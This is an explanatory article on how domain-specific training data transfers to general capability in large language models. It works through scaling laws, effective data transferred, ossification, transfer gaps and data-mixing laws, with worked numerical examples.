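# When Domain-Specific Data Improves General Capability in Large Models

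## What transfer and general capability mean

Domain-specific data is training material with a single subject or form, such as source code, court rulings or traffic camera footage. Developers of large AI models mix many such domains together, and data from one can affect a model's performance in others. Researchers call this transfer, meaning the gain or loss on one domain or task from training on another. For example, training on a lot of code may make a model better at arithmetic or law, or only at coding. The extent of transfer matters in practice because firms and governments hold large bodies of data that nobody else can use, and some analysts, including Luong (2026) in *Two Loops*, expect industrial data to help give a country an advantage in AI.

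### How a model learns from data

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Loss measures the remaining error as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better.

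Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as legal questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For this stage, developers need tasks and a way to check the results, but no good answers for the model to copy.

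Loss falls in a regular way as models and data sets grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results, a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. A, B, a and b are fitted constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

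Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With those values, the three terms add up to a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. Doubling the data lowers the last term to 0.0583 and the loss to 1.9570, which raises the probability the model typically gives the right token from 13.9% to 14.1%. Small differences in loss matter a good deal. Chinchilla beat the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens, on a large range of tests, though the formula puts the gap between their losses at just 0.026.

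The law is more a convenient formula than a theory. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that it often fits markedly worse than other methods. In *Skaling* (2026), a version that ties the size and data terms together predicted most held-out training runs more accurately. A more obvious defect for studying transfer is that D counts every token the same, whether it comes from Python code or a sonnet.

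### Domains, mixtures and what "narrow" means

A domain is a kind of data with its own subject or form, so the term is ambiguous. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages separately by topic and by format (meaning style, intent and venue), with 24 categories in each scheme. A page about medicine might be a research summary, an advertisement or an argument on a patients' forum, so two developers who have both added "medical data" may have added quite different things.

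The data mixture is the share of training tokens that comes from each domain. Chinchilla's was 45% general web pages, 30% books, 10% a second collection of web text, 10% news, 4% code from GitHub and 1% Wikipedia. These shares were chosen and did not follow the size of each source. Code took up more disk space than any other source, 3.1 terabytes, but training used only about an eighth of it. Wikipedia took up 0.001 terabytes, and training went through it more than three times.

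A data stock is a body of data that one organisation or state holds and does not share. People often call such stocks narrow, which can refer to their subject, format or owner. A hospital group's patient notes are private and narrow in subject, though written in ordinary prose. Traffic-camera footage has one format but shows weather, crowds, vehicles and accidents. Court rulings keep to one subject, but in many countries anyone may download them.

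Who owns a dataset affects who can train on it, but not how widely the benefit spreads. Suppose one firm owned all the world's source code. The archive would be private and uniform in format, but its programs would deal with banking, physics, games and payrolls. Writing them takes planning and exact step-by-step inference, which many other kinds of work also need. A model trained on the archive could therefore improve well outside programming.

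### Measuring general capability

General capability is the common factor in a model's scores on many different tasks. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is a well-known estimate. An earlier version combined 39 benchmarks, and the version in Epoch AI's later documentation combines 41.

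Epoch AI places models on a single capability scale using a method from school examinations, where pupils who sit different papers must be compared. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty Q and a slope s. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − Q))). A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score climbs from there. The fitting program searches for the values of C, Q and s that best match all the observed scores at once, so two models can share a scale without having taken the same tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November 2026.

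One number can summarise many benchmarks only because their scores rise together. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, a surprisingly small drop. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks to a single factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an exception, a correlation of only 0.04 between a test of short programs and a test of hard general knowledge. However, the knowledge test is not among the eight benchmarks the paper lists as having at least five models in common, so the figure deserves little weight.

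### Why a common factor says little about any one domain

Models on a leaderboard differ in size, age, training method and data all at once, so the common factor in their scores isn't necessarily a kind of intelligence that good data improves. A general gain can also arise without data from a new domain. Chinchilla and Gopher were trained with the same compute on nearly the same data mixture, but Chinchilla was smaller and trained on far more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both on 19 kinds of text, from patents to film subtitles, and Chinchilla's error was lower on every one.

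Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested whether apparent shared ability partly reflects model size, using 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and Kearns interprets it as a proxy for model size. That interpretation may be a little strong, since size explained slightly under half of the differences in the factor. Controlling for the number of parameters cut the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so scale accounted for a good part of what looked like shared ability, though a solid positive correlation remained.

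Developers of the newest models mostly keep parameter counts secret, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release date instead. Across 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, the leading component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, and release date explained about half of the differences in the leading factor. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models, the uncertainty range for the drop includes zero. Zhu also predicted scores on benchmarks of paid professional work from the other tests. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. A single index therefore captures most but not all of the differences between models.

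Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two explanations for why scores on unrelated tasks rise together. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on all of them, so whatever improves that ability improves every score. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and rich developers pay for each in turn. The difference matters to anyone who holds one kind of data, because in a contingent world that data improves only one ability and the holder must pay to develop the rest.

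Benchmark scores look much the same in either case. The post does find a weak second component on which Claude models stand out. They are strong at multi-step computer work and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, as one would expect if Anthropic had invested more in the first than in the others. This is slight evidence for the contingent world, as the post acknowledges.

Later scores are also uneven across domains, but only slightly. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 on software engineering. These domain scores differ from the models' overall scores by two to four points, much less than the 24 points that separate GPT-5 from Fable 5.2.

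Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on a composite index despite being very capable in its own field, so the index can miss a real but narrow gain. Developers can also train models specifically for the benchmarks. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that such an index tracks a model's propensity to get high scores, which is related to capability but not the same thing.

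### Four outcomes of adding a domain

An ablation, an experiment that removes or varies one ingredient of training and holds the rest fixed, avoids these problems. A researcher trains two models that differ only in whether the mixture includes domain A, then compares their losses on the same test text from another domain, B. The transfer from A to B is the loss without A minus the loss with A, so a positive number is a gain. The test text has to be the same for both models because some domains are easier to predict than others. For example, Chinchilla's loss was 0.337 bits per byte on GitHub code and 0.559 on medical abstracts, but this difference doesn't show that it is better at programming than at medicine.

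Repeating the comparison over many domains gives one of four results. In the first, the model improves on A and on most of the unlike tasks, and a firm that alone held A could have a broad advantage over its rivals. In the second, the model improves only on A, which gives such a firm a narrow advantage, though it can be a lucrative one. In the third, the model does not improve even on A, perhaps because the rest of the mixture already teaches whatever A contains. In the fourth, the model improves on A but gets worse at other tasks.

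Tests on A alone can identify "no gain" but cannot tell the other three results apart. A company that reports a better medical model after adding medical records to its training data has shown that the records help with medicine, but not whether they help with anything else.

The design of the comparison also affects the result. If the researcher keeps the total number of tokens fixed, each token of A replaces a token of something else, so worse performance on other domains may come from the missing material rather than from A itself. If the researcher adds A on top, the second model gets more training, and under the basic scaling law more tokens of almost anything lower the loss a little. A careful researcher therefore also trains a third model with the same number of extra tokens from the general mixture, and credits A only with any gain beyond what that model shows.

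### Two directions of transfer

Most research on transfer studies how broad training helps a model on a narrow task. For example, a developer pretrains a model on a broad mixture of data, fine-tunes it on a small set of court rulings, and measures how much better it does on rulings than a model without the broad pretraining. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) surveys this work, and the studies it tabulates under domain adaptation all begin with pretraining and measure the result on a smaller target. The benefit of pretraining is well established, is greatest when target data is scarce, and follows a power law.

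Transfer in the opposite direction, from narrow to general, would mean that training on the court rulings helps the model with something other than law. Researchers have less evidence about this direction, partly because testing it takes more compute. They can run hundreds of fine-tuning experiments on one pretrained model, but to test what a domain contributes to pretraining, they have to pretrain again for each domain they leave out. Success in one direction also doesn't imply success in the other. Pretraining on the web prepares a model for court rulings partly because the web contains a good deal of law, whereas court rulings contain hardly any chemistry.

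## Measuring transfer in units of data

A natural unit for transfer from a broad corpus to a narrow domain is the amount of narrow data that pretraining saves. For a developer with a million characters of court rulings, it is more useful to know that pretraining had the same effect as another hundred million characters of rulings than that it lowered the loss by 0.3. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) introduced this measure, using Python code as the narrow domain.

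### Effective data transferred

Hernandez and colleagues trained transformer language models under three curricula. They trained some models from scratch on Python alone. They pretrained others on web pages, Wikipedia and books, and the rest on an equal mix of text and non-Python code, mostly C, Java, JavaScript and C++, then fine-tuned both groups on Python. Model sizes and Python dataset sizes each spanned four orders of magnitude. They trained every model until its loss on unseen Python stopped falling.

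To find what pretraining was worth, take a pretrained model, fine-tune it on D_F characters of Python and note its loss. Then find how much Python a from-scratch model of the same size needs to reach the same loss. Subtract D_F, and what remains is the effective data transferred, D_T. Where Python was scarce, one formula fitted the results well:

D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

N is the number of parameters, excluding the vocabulary and position embeddings. Python data is "scarce" when there is at most a tenth of what a model of that size would need to reach 99% of its performance with unlimited Python. For pretraining on text, k is 1.9 × 10^4, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. For pretraining on a mixture of text and other code, k is 2.1 × 10^5, α is 0.096 and β is 0.38.

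Suppose a model with 40 million parameters is trained on 300,000 characters of Python. For text, (3 × 10^5)^0.18 is 9.7 and (4 × 10^7)^0.38 is 774. Multiplying these together and by k gives about 1.4 × 10^8 characters, some 470 times the amount of Python used in training. For the mixture, the same calculation gives about 5.5 × 10^8 characters, or 1,800 times. Hernandez and colleagues read a factor of roughly 1,000 off their text curve for this case, about double what the formula gives. An error of that size is unremarkable for a formula that covers four orders of magnitude in model size and three in data, but it makes D_T better for comparing orders of magnitude than for planning a budget.

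The multiplier shrinks quickly as target data accumulates. For the same model, the multiplier from text pretraining is about 70 with 3 million characters of Python and about 11 with 30 million, if the formula still holds there. On a fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch soon stopped improving with size, while pretrained models continued to improve.

Web text may already contain some Python, in which case part of the measured transfer is just training on the target. Before any fine-tuning, the larger text models performed as if they had trained on Python amounting to 0.3% of the text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added a known 0.3% of Python to the text. If the text had already contained that much, the effective data should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold instead, and they concluded that most of the effect was real transfer. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks,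 because a hidden share of about 0.1% would fit the same numbers if each character of Python improves the model more when mixed with text than alone.

### What the exponents measure

Hernandez and colleagues propose that α measures how close the pretraining data is to the target, with a smaller α meaning closer. If the pretraining corpus were itself Python, pretraining would be worth a fixed number of Python characters, however many more the developer added later. D_T would then not depend on D_F, and α would be zero. With a distant corpus, much of what the model has learned becomes usable only after it has seen enough Python to connect the two, so D_T grows with D_F and α is larger. The measured values fit this interpretation, since the mixture containing other code has about half the α of plain text, but two values are limited evidence.

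α measures closeness in one direction only. It is 0.18 from text to Python, but the value from Python to text would need separate experiments and could be quite different.

The exponents can also be used to compare the effects of model size and data. Ten times the parameters multiplies D_T by 10^0.38, or 2.4, and a hundred times the Python multiplies it by 100^0.18, or 2.3, so the two have about the same effect. This reduces the advantage of holding scarce data, because a competitor with a hundredth as much can make up the difference with a model ten times larger, as long as both remain in the low-data range. For the mixture, where α is smaller, matching the effect of ten times the parameters would take about 9,000 times the Python.

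For a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), the formula implies that text pretraining would be worth 3.7 × 10^8 characters of Python when the model has trained on only one character of Python. Pretraining on the mixture would be worth 4.1 × 10^9. Hernandez and colleagues call these estimates speculative because they require extrapolating the formula by two orders of magnitude in model size and five in data. They had expected that making half the pretraining corpus non-Python code would increase the effective data more than tenfold, and they took the modest gain as evidence for training on exactly the data one cares about.

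Later work on larger models mostly agrees that size helps. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of eight open Qwen models, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on up to 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text. The larger models closed more of the gap to the next larger unadapted model, though each unit of compute improved the quality of written answers only about a tenth as much at the largest size as at the smallest. Doll and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Malaquias Junior and colleagues, which used Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text and models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Specialised models beat general ones at every size for the same compute, and the advantage grew with size, contrary to the researchers' expectations. In image recognition, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer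 Learning* (2025) ranks the amount of pretraining data as the strongest influence on performance in a target task, followed by model size and then fine-tuning data.

A measure based on loss can still hide the kind of improvement a model has made. Doll and colleagues tracked accuracy on medical exam questions alongside another model's preferences between written answers. The preferences reached 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for exam accuracy. Much of the early gain was in style, while factual quality kept improving until the end of training. Only six models could be compared on both measures, and the difference in speed was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The result is still a reason for caution when a company demonstrates a specialist model that sounds like a doctor.

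### Ossification

Pretraining can also hurt. Hernandez and colleagues found that, with more than 10^8 characters of Python, models of about a million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained. Small pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the Python needed to bring a from-scratch model close to its best. They call this ossification, meaning that pretraining leaves the weights in a state from which the model has trouble recovering, so it can't make full use of abundant target data. Better tuning might have closed the gap, and larger models might behave differently, but Hernandez and colleagues tested neither possibility.

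Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) found a similar crossover at a larger scale in *ATLAS*, a study of 774 training runs on many languages. They compared 2-billion-parameter models trained on one language from scratch with models fine-tuned from a multilingual checkpoint. The fine-tuned models led at first, but the from-scratch models overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Longpre and colleagues don't suggest why. The compute needed to reach the crossover grew as model size to the power 1.65, which implies that the data needed grew as roughly the power 0.65, so larger models benefit from pretraining for longer. People with narrow text data will seldom have enough to reach the crossover, since 144 billion tokens is about a tenth of Chinchilla's training run.

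The crossover can come much sooner when the pretraining data is far from the target. *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data* (2026) reports on a control model pretrained on synthetic data containing no robots, then fine-tuned on real robot datasets. The pretrained model did better than a from-scratch model on small samples, but on some datasets the from-scratch model was ahead after only 1,000 to 5,000 examples.

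Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether scale prevents the more general loss of a network's ability to learn. They trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, five billion tokens at a time, and after each round measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Early rounds helped, but eventually every model learned Vietnamese more slowly. The onset of the loss, counted in blocks of five billion tokens, was 1.3 × 10^−5 · P^0.83, where P is the number of parameters. Scale therefore delays the loss but doesn't prevent it, and the delay grows less than proportionally with model size.

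By that formula, a model with a billion parameters starts to lose ground after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 8 billion after about 10 trillion. Meta's Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion, so it may be past that point. However, this applies the formula to a model 25 times larger than any in the experiment, and the measured effects were small. A developer who follows Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter would stay far below the threshold at any model size now in use. The risk is mostly to small models that developers train for a very long time because they are cheap to run.

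Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, report an effect that looks like ossification but seems to have a different cause. They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the 2.3 trillion version before fine-tuning, but afterward it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a reasoning test. In a controlled experiment on much smaller models, they added random noise of fixed strength to the weights, and the damage grew steadily with the length of pretraining.

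An overtrained model is fragile, while an ossified one resists change. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) supports this distinction, reporting that overtrained models learn new material readily and forget old material just as readily. Springer and colleagues did not see overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter model at up to 3 trillion tokens. An ossified model learns little from a valuable narrow dataset, while an overtrained one learns from it but loses some of the abilities it already had.

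### The transfer gap

Hernandez and colleagues varied model size and target data but only one target domain. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, held model size fixed and varied the amount of pretraining and the target. The law, borrowed from earlier work on images, is

L = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

L is the loss on the target domain, p the number of pretraining steps, f the number of fine-tuning tokens and E the irreducible loss, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' law. The exponents α and β are unrelated to those in the formula for D_T. As p grows, A · p^−α shrinks towards zero, leaving only G inside the brackets. G is the transfer gap, the part of the loss that unlimited pretraining on the broad corpus would never remove and only target data can reduce.

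Barnett used Pythia, a family of open models with saved versions from throughout training, all pretrained on a large public collection of text called the Pile. The experiment took 15 saved versions of the 2.8-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned each on between 10 and 1,100 tokens from five datasets, 750 runs in all. The values that fitted best were:

| Target data | A | α | G | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
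| Fictional encyclopedia | 284.8 | 0.730 | 2.570 | 0.123 | 0.538 |
| Statistics textbook | 177.3 | 0.627 | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.367 |
| Enron emails | 181.5 | 0.611 | 0.595 | 0.159 | 1.373 |
| House cat genome | 43.6 | 0.718 | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2.677 |
| New mathematics papers | 318.0 | 0.756 | 0.166 | 0.059 | 1.758 |

The pretraining exponent α barely changes from row to row. Pretraining seems to lower the loss at a similar rate for every target dataset, and the datasets differ more in where that improvement stops and how fast target data lowers the loss. The encyclopedia has by far the largest gap. GPT-3.5 wrote its biographies, which are set in an invented world, and a simulation kept them consistent. The English is ordinary but the facts appear nowhere else, so it is the closest in the table to a private dataset.

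The table shows when collecting more target data is worthwhile. After full pretraining (about 143,000 steps) and 1,100 tokens of fine-tuning, ten times more pretraining would lower the loss on the encyclopedia by about 0.017, while ten times more target data would lower it by about 0.27. For the mathematics papers, the corresponding reductions are 0.022 and 0.017, so a developer may as well keep adding general text. All 750 runs together took less than a millionth of the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3 70B, so a hospital or a shipping company could estimate the gap for its own records before spending much on them.

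The cat genome result needs the most careful interpretation. A genome resembles web text less than anything else in the table, and Barnett expected a large gap, but it came out at 0.548, slightly below the gap for emails that the Pile already contained. The gap is small because a DNA sequence looks nearly random to a language model, which has little left to learn once it has picked up the general pattern. This is why the genome's irreducible loss, shown in the last column, is the highest of the five. Barnett compares it to fine-tuning on random digits. A small gap can therefore mean either that the broad corpus already covers the domain or that the domain has little in it to learn. A factory with a large archive of noisy sensor readings would have to look at E as well as G to know which.

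Even E is uncertain, because it describes unlimited data and the experiment stopped at 1,100 tokens. For the encyclopedia, the 95% range for E is 0.05 to 0.81, and a version of the law without E predicted held-out results equally well.

The two laws also disagree. Setting Barnett's loss with pretraining equal to the loss without it, and solving for the target data, gives a formula in which pretraining multiplies that data by the same factor whether there are 10 tokens of it or 1,000. Under the formula for D_T, the factor falls as target data grows. Both could hold within their own ranges, because Barnett's largest fine-tuning set was about a hundredth the size of the smallest that Hernandez and colleagues used. Barnett's formula also fails when there is no pretraining. It gives a loss of about 288 on the encyclopedia, while a model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss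 of about 10.8. The formula is sound enough for comparing one amount of pretraining with another, but not for comparing pretraining with none.

### From the narrow domain back to the general

Both laws, like most research on transfer, describe transfer from a broad corpus to a narrow target. Neither estimates how much general text a million characters of Python would replace, which the owner of a narrow dataset would need to know to claim a broad advantage. Hernandez and colleagues listed experiments with a much more general target as future work. The models were also small. Barnett's had 2.8 billion parameters, and the largest in the 2021 experiments were about a hundredth the size of GPT-3.

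Longpre and colleagues measured transfer between languages in tokens, in both directions. They trained a model half on language A and half on language B, and counted the total tokens it needed to match the loss on B that a B-only model reaches after 42 billion. A total of 84 billion means A contributed nothing, a lower total means A helped, and a higher total means A hurt. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest of a table of 38 languages. Related languages that share a script, such as French and Spanish, tended to help each other equally. Over all pairs, the correlation between the help A gives B and the help B gives A was close to zero (−0.11). English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but seemed to gain less from the others than they gained from it. If domains behave like languages, a broad domain that helps a narrow one may get little help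 in return.

Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, tested the reverse direction more directly. They pretrained models of 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters on web text, continued training on a narrower collection, and tracked the loss on web text throughout. It usually rose, drifting towards the loss that a model trained only on the narrow collection would have on web text. If the pretrained model starts below that level, further narrow training never brings its web-text loss back to where it started. If the model starts above it, because pretraining stopped early or because the narrow data closely resembles the web, the loss rises at first and can then fall below its starting point. Legal documents raised the web-text loss more sharply than a collection closer to the web did, and mixing some of the original text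 back in slowed the rise.

A leading developer's model is thoroughly pretrained, so by this account adding narrow domain data at the end of pretraining should not lower its general loss. But the model could reason better even if it predicts web text slightly worse. Domain data may also help more when it is included from the start of pretraining, as *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) argues it does for performance in the domain itself.

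*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) used task performance instead of loss to compare general Qwen2.5 models with versions that had continued pretraining on code or mathematics. On 12 benchmarks, it counted the questions that each specialised model newly got right and newly got wrong, correcting for lucky guesses. Gains in the specialised domain rarely carried over to other tasks. Larger models forgot less but transferred only marginally more, and the mathematics models forgot the most. Some of the apparent forgetting was due to format. For example, a code model might answer a question about American presidents and then append a program, which made its answer hard to score.

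Continued pretraining does not always harm general capability. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that continuing to train six models on newer text changed the average score on thirteen general benchmarks by no more than 0.01. That text was not limited to a narrow subject, so it is an easier case than a company's archive.

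## How domains compete and share within a training mixture

Developers usually mix many domains into a single pretraining run instead of training on a broad corpus and then on a narrow one. Adding a private dataset reduces the other data's share of the mixture, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how the domains affect one another.

### Predicting loss from the mixture

At Apple, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, extended Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law with a term for the mixture. Their additive law is

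L = E + 1/(Σ C_i · h_i^γ_i) + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss on one target domain. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, a and b are fitted constants, as before. The share of tokens from domain i is h_i, and the shares add up to 1. C_i measures how much domain i helps with the target, and γ_i determines how that help grows with the domain's share. The sum runs over all the domains, and a larger sum means a lower loss. A bigger model or a longer run doesn't shrink the mixture term, so a poor mixture raises the loss at any scale. With seven domains the law has 19 constants, and each target domain needs its own set.

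The joint law also lets the mixture affect the other terms. A becomes (Σ P_i · h_i)^p and B becomes (Σ Q_i · h_i)^q, where P_i and Q_i are new constants for each domain. These bring the total number of constants to 33.

Under the additive law, the best mixture is the same for small and large models. The shares appear only in the mixture term, while N and D appear only in the other two, so making the model larger lowers the loss of every mixture by the same amount. Under the joint law, the best mixture can change with model size, because a high value of A adds more loss to a small model than to a large one. When Shukor and colleagues applied the joint law to models trained on text and images together, the best mixture for larger models had a greater share of plain text.

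To fit the laws, they trained language models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters on between 4 and 46 billion tokens, with 20 to 60 different mixtures at each size. The data came from SlimPajama, a public collection with seven domains. They then tested the laws on larger models, of up to 7 billion parameters, with new mixtures. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the average gaps between predicted and actual loss were:

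| Target domain | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| GitHub (code) | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| StackExchange (questions and answers) | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |

The additive law has an average error of 1.39% and the joint law 1.30%, though the additive law is more accurate in five of the seven domains. These errors are about as large as the loss gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, which the basic scaling law predicts to be about 1.3% with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants. But a developer choosing a mixture only needs to rank the options correctly, and an error that affects all mixtures equally doesn't change their ranking.

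The mixtures used to fit the laws gave every domain at least 10% of the tokens, so with seven domains none could have more than 40%. The recommended shares sometimes fall outside that range. For one target, the recommended share for Wikipedia was zero, which Shukor and colleagues raised to 1% by hand. The laws are not a reliable guide to domains with tiny shares, which is where most private datasets would start. For example, a dataset of 14 billion tokens would make up 1% of a training run as long as Chinchilla's.

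They also trained 7-billion-parameter models on the recommended mixtures. One mixture minimised the predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality collection of instructions and answers. Compared with SlimPajama's natural proportions, it raised StackExchange from 3.3% to 13.5% of the tokens and cut Common Crawl from 52% to 37%. The model trained on this mixture scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects, while the model trained on the natural mixture scored 25%, the same as guessing. Scores on two tests of common sense did not change, and on a set of hard school science questions the natural mixture did slightly better, 43% against 40%. The blend can matter a good deal for some general abilities, though in this case any rival with the same public data could copy it.

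In a smaller experiment with four domains, Shukor and colleagues report that when a developer cares about several domains in given proportions, the best training mixture almost never matches those proportions. The exception is a developer who cares about only one domain, for whom the best mixture under the law is that domain alone. This assumes an endless supply of fresh text in each domain, and the best mixture changes when the target data is scarce.

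### What a mixture experiment can identify

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, had earlier proposed an exponential form. In its simplest version, the loss on domain i is

L_i = c_i + k_i · exp(Σ t_ij · h_j)

The constant c_i is the part of the loss that no mixture can reduce, and k_i scales the part that the mixture can reduce. The constant t_ij describes the effect of domain j's share on domain i. If t_ij is −2 and the constant for the domain it displaces is zero, ten more percentage points of domain j multiply the reducible loss by exp(−0.2), or 0.82. Shukor and colleagues compared this exponential law with their own additive law on models of a single size, fitting 25 mixtures and predicting 59 others. Errors ranged across domains from 0.21% to 0.44% for the exponential law and from 0.12% to 0.19% for the additive law.

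Such experiments can show that code helps with mathematics more than novels do, but not that code helps in any absolute sense. Because the shares always add up to 1, adding the same number to every t_ij only multiplies the exponential by a constant, and changing k_i can cancel that constant. Measuring the absolute effect requires also varying the total number of tokens.

Fitted mixing laws are also unreliable in practice. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods gave inconsistent gains because they set the parameters of their mixing laws inaccurately. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists poor transfer of mixtures between models, domains and validation sets among the field's main unsolved problems.

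### Why domains interact

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a reason for the patterns that these laws describe. They start from an earlier theory in which a model learns many separate skills, most common first. A skill is any small unit of knowledge or technique. Within a domain, a skill's frequency falls off as a power of its rank, and each skill the model lacks adds a fixed error whenever the text calls for it. If the model has learned the x most common skills in a domain, the remaining loss is c/x^b.

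Dai and Zheng assume that all domains have their most common skills, such as basic grammar, logic and arithmetic, in common. Rare skills belong to one domain each. They call this structure a "shared head" and a "disjoint tail". The model has room for only N skills. It learns the shared ones, and training then divides the remaining room among the specialised skills so as to minimise

Σ h_i · c_i / x_i^b_i

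where x_i is the number of skills the model learns in domain i. Raising a domain's share makes its rare skills more valuable to learn, so training gives them more room and leaves less for the others. Two domains with nothing in common still affect each other in this way, because they compete for the same capacity.

Competition for capacity can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the best mixture would always match the developer's priorities, because training already minimises the loss weighted by the shares. Shukor and colleagues found that the two differ. Dai and Zheng therefore add a term for the number of examples:

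L_i = c_i / x_i^b_i + A_i / (D · h_i)^a_i + E_i

D · h_i is the number of training tokens from domain i, and A_i is larger for domains that are harder to learn. Extra examples reduce the loss more in a hard domain than in an easy one, so the best mixture gives hard domains a larger share of the data than their weight in the developer's priorities.

The proof of the formula covers a linear model that sees each example once, which is much simpler than a transformer. For real language models, the formula is a hypothesis supported by how well it fits. On 64 one-billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures of 17 domains, it predicted held-out losses with an average error of 1.53%, compared with 2.06% for a version that includes only competition, 2.21% for the additive law, and 6.99% for the exponential law.

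The additive law needs 595 fitted constants for 17 domains, because it gives each pair of domains its own coefficients. Dai and Zheng's full formula needs 85, and the version with competition alone needs 51. Neither of these has constants for particular pairs, so neither can represent a special relationship between, say, code and mathematics. Both still fit very well, which suggests that much of the interaction between domains is plain competition. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the additive law, though, because it had to estimate 35 constants for each target domain from fewer than 64 mixtures.

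The formula also predicted mixtures for larger models. Dai and Zheng fitted it on 122-million-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens, then used it to choose a mixture for a billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens. That mixture achieved the same loss as a mixture the additive law had derived from much larger runs. In another test, a mixture adjusted for a 700-million-parameter model beat the one suited to a 200-million-parameter model, which suggests that the best mixture changes with scale.

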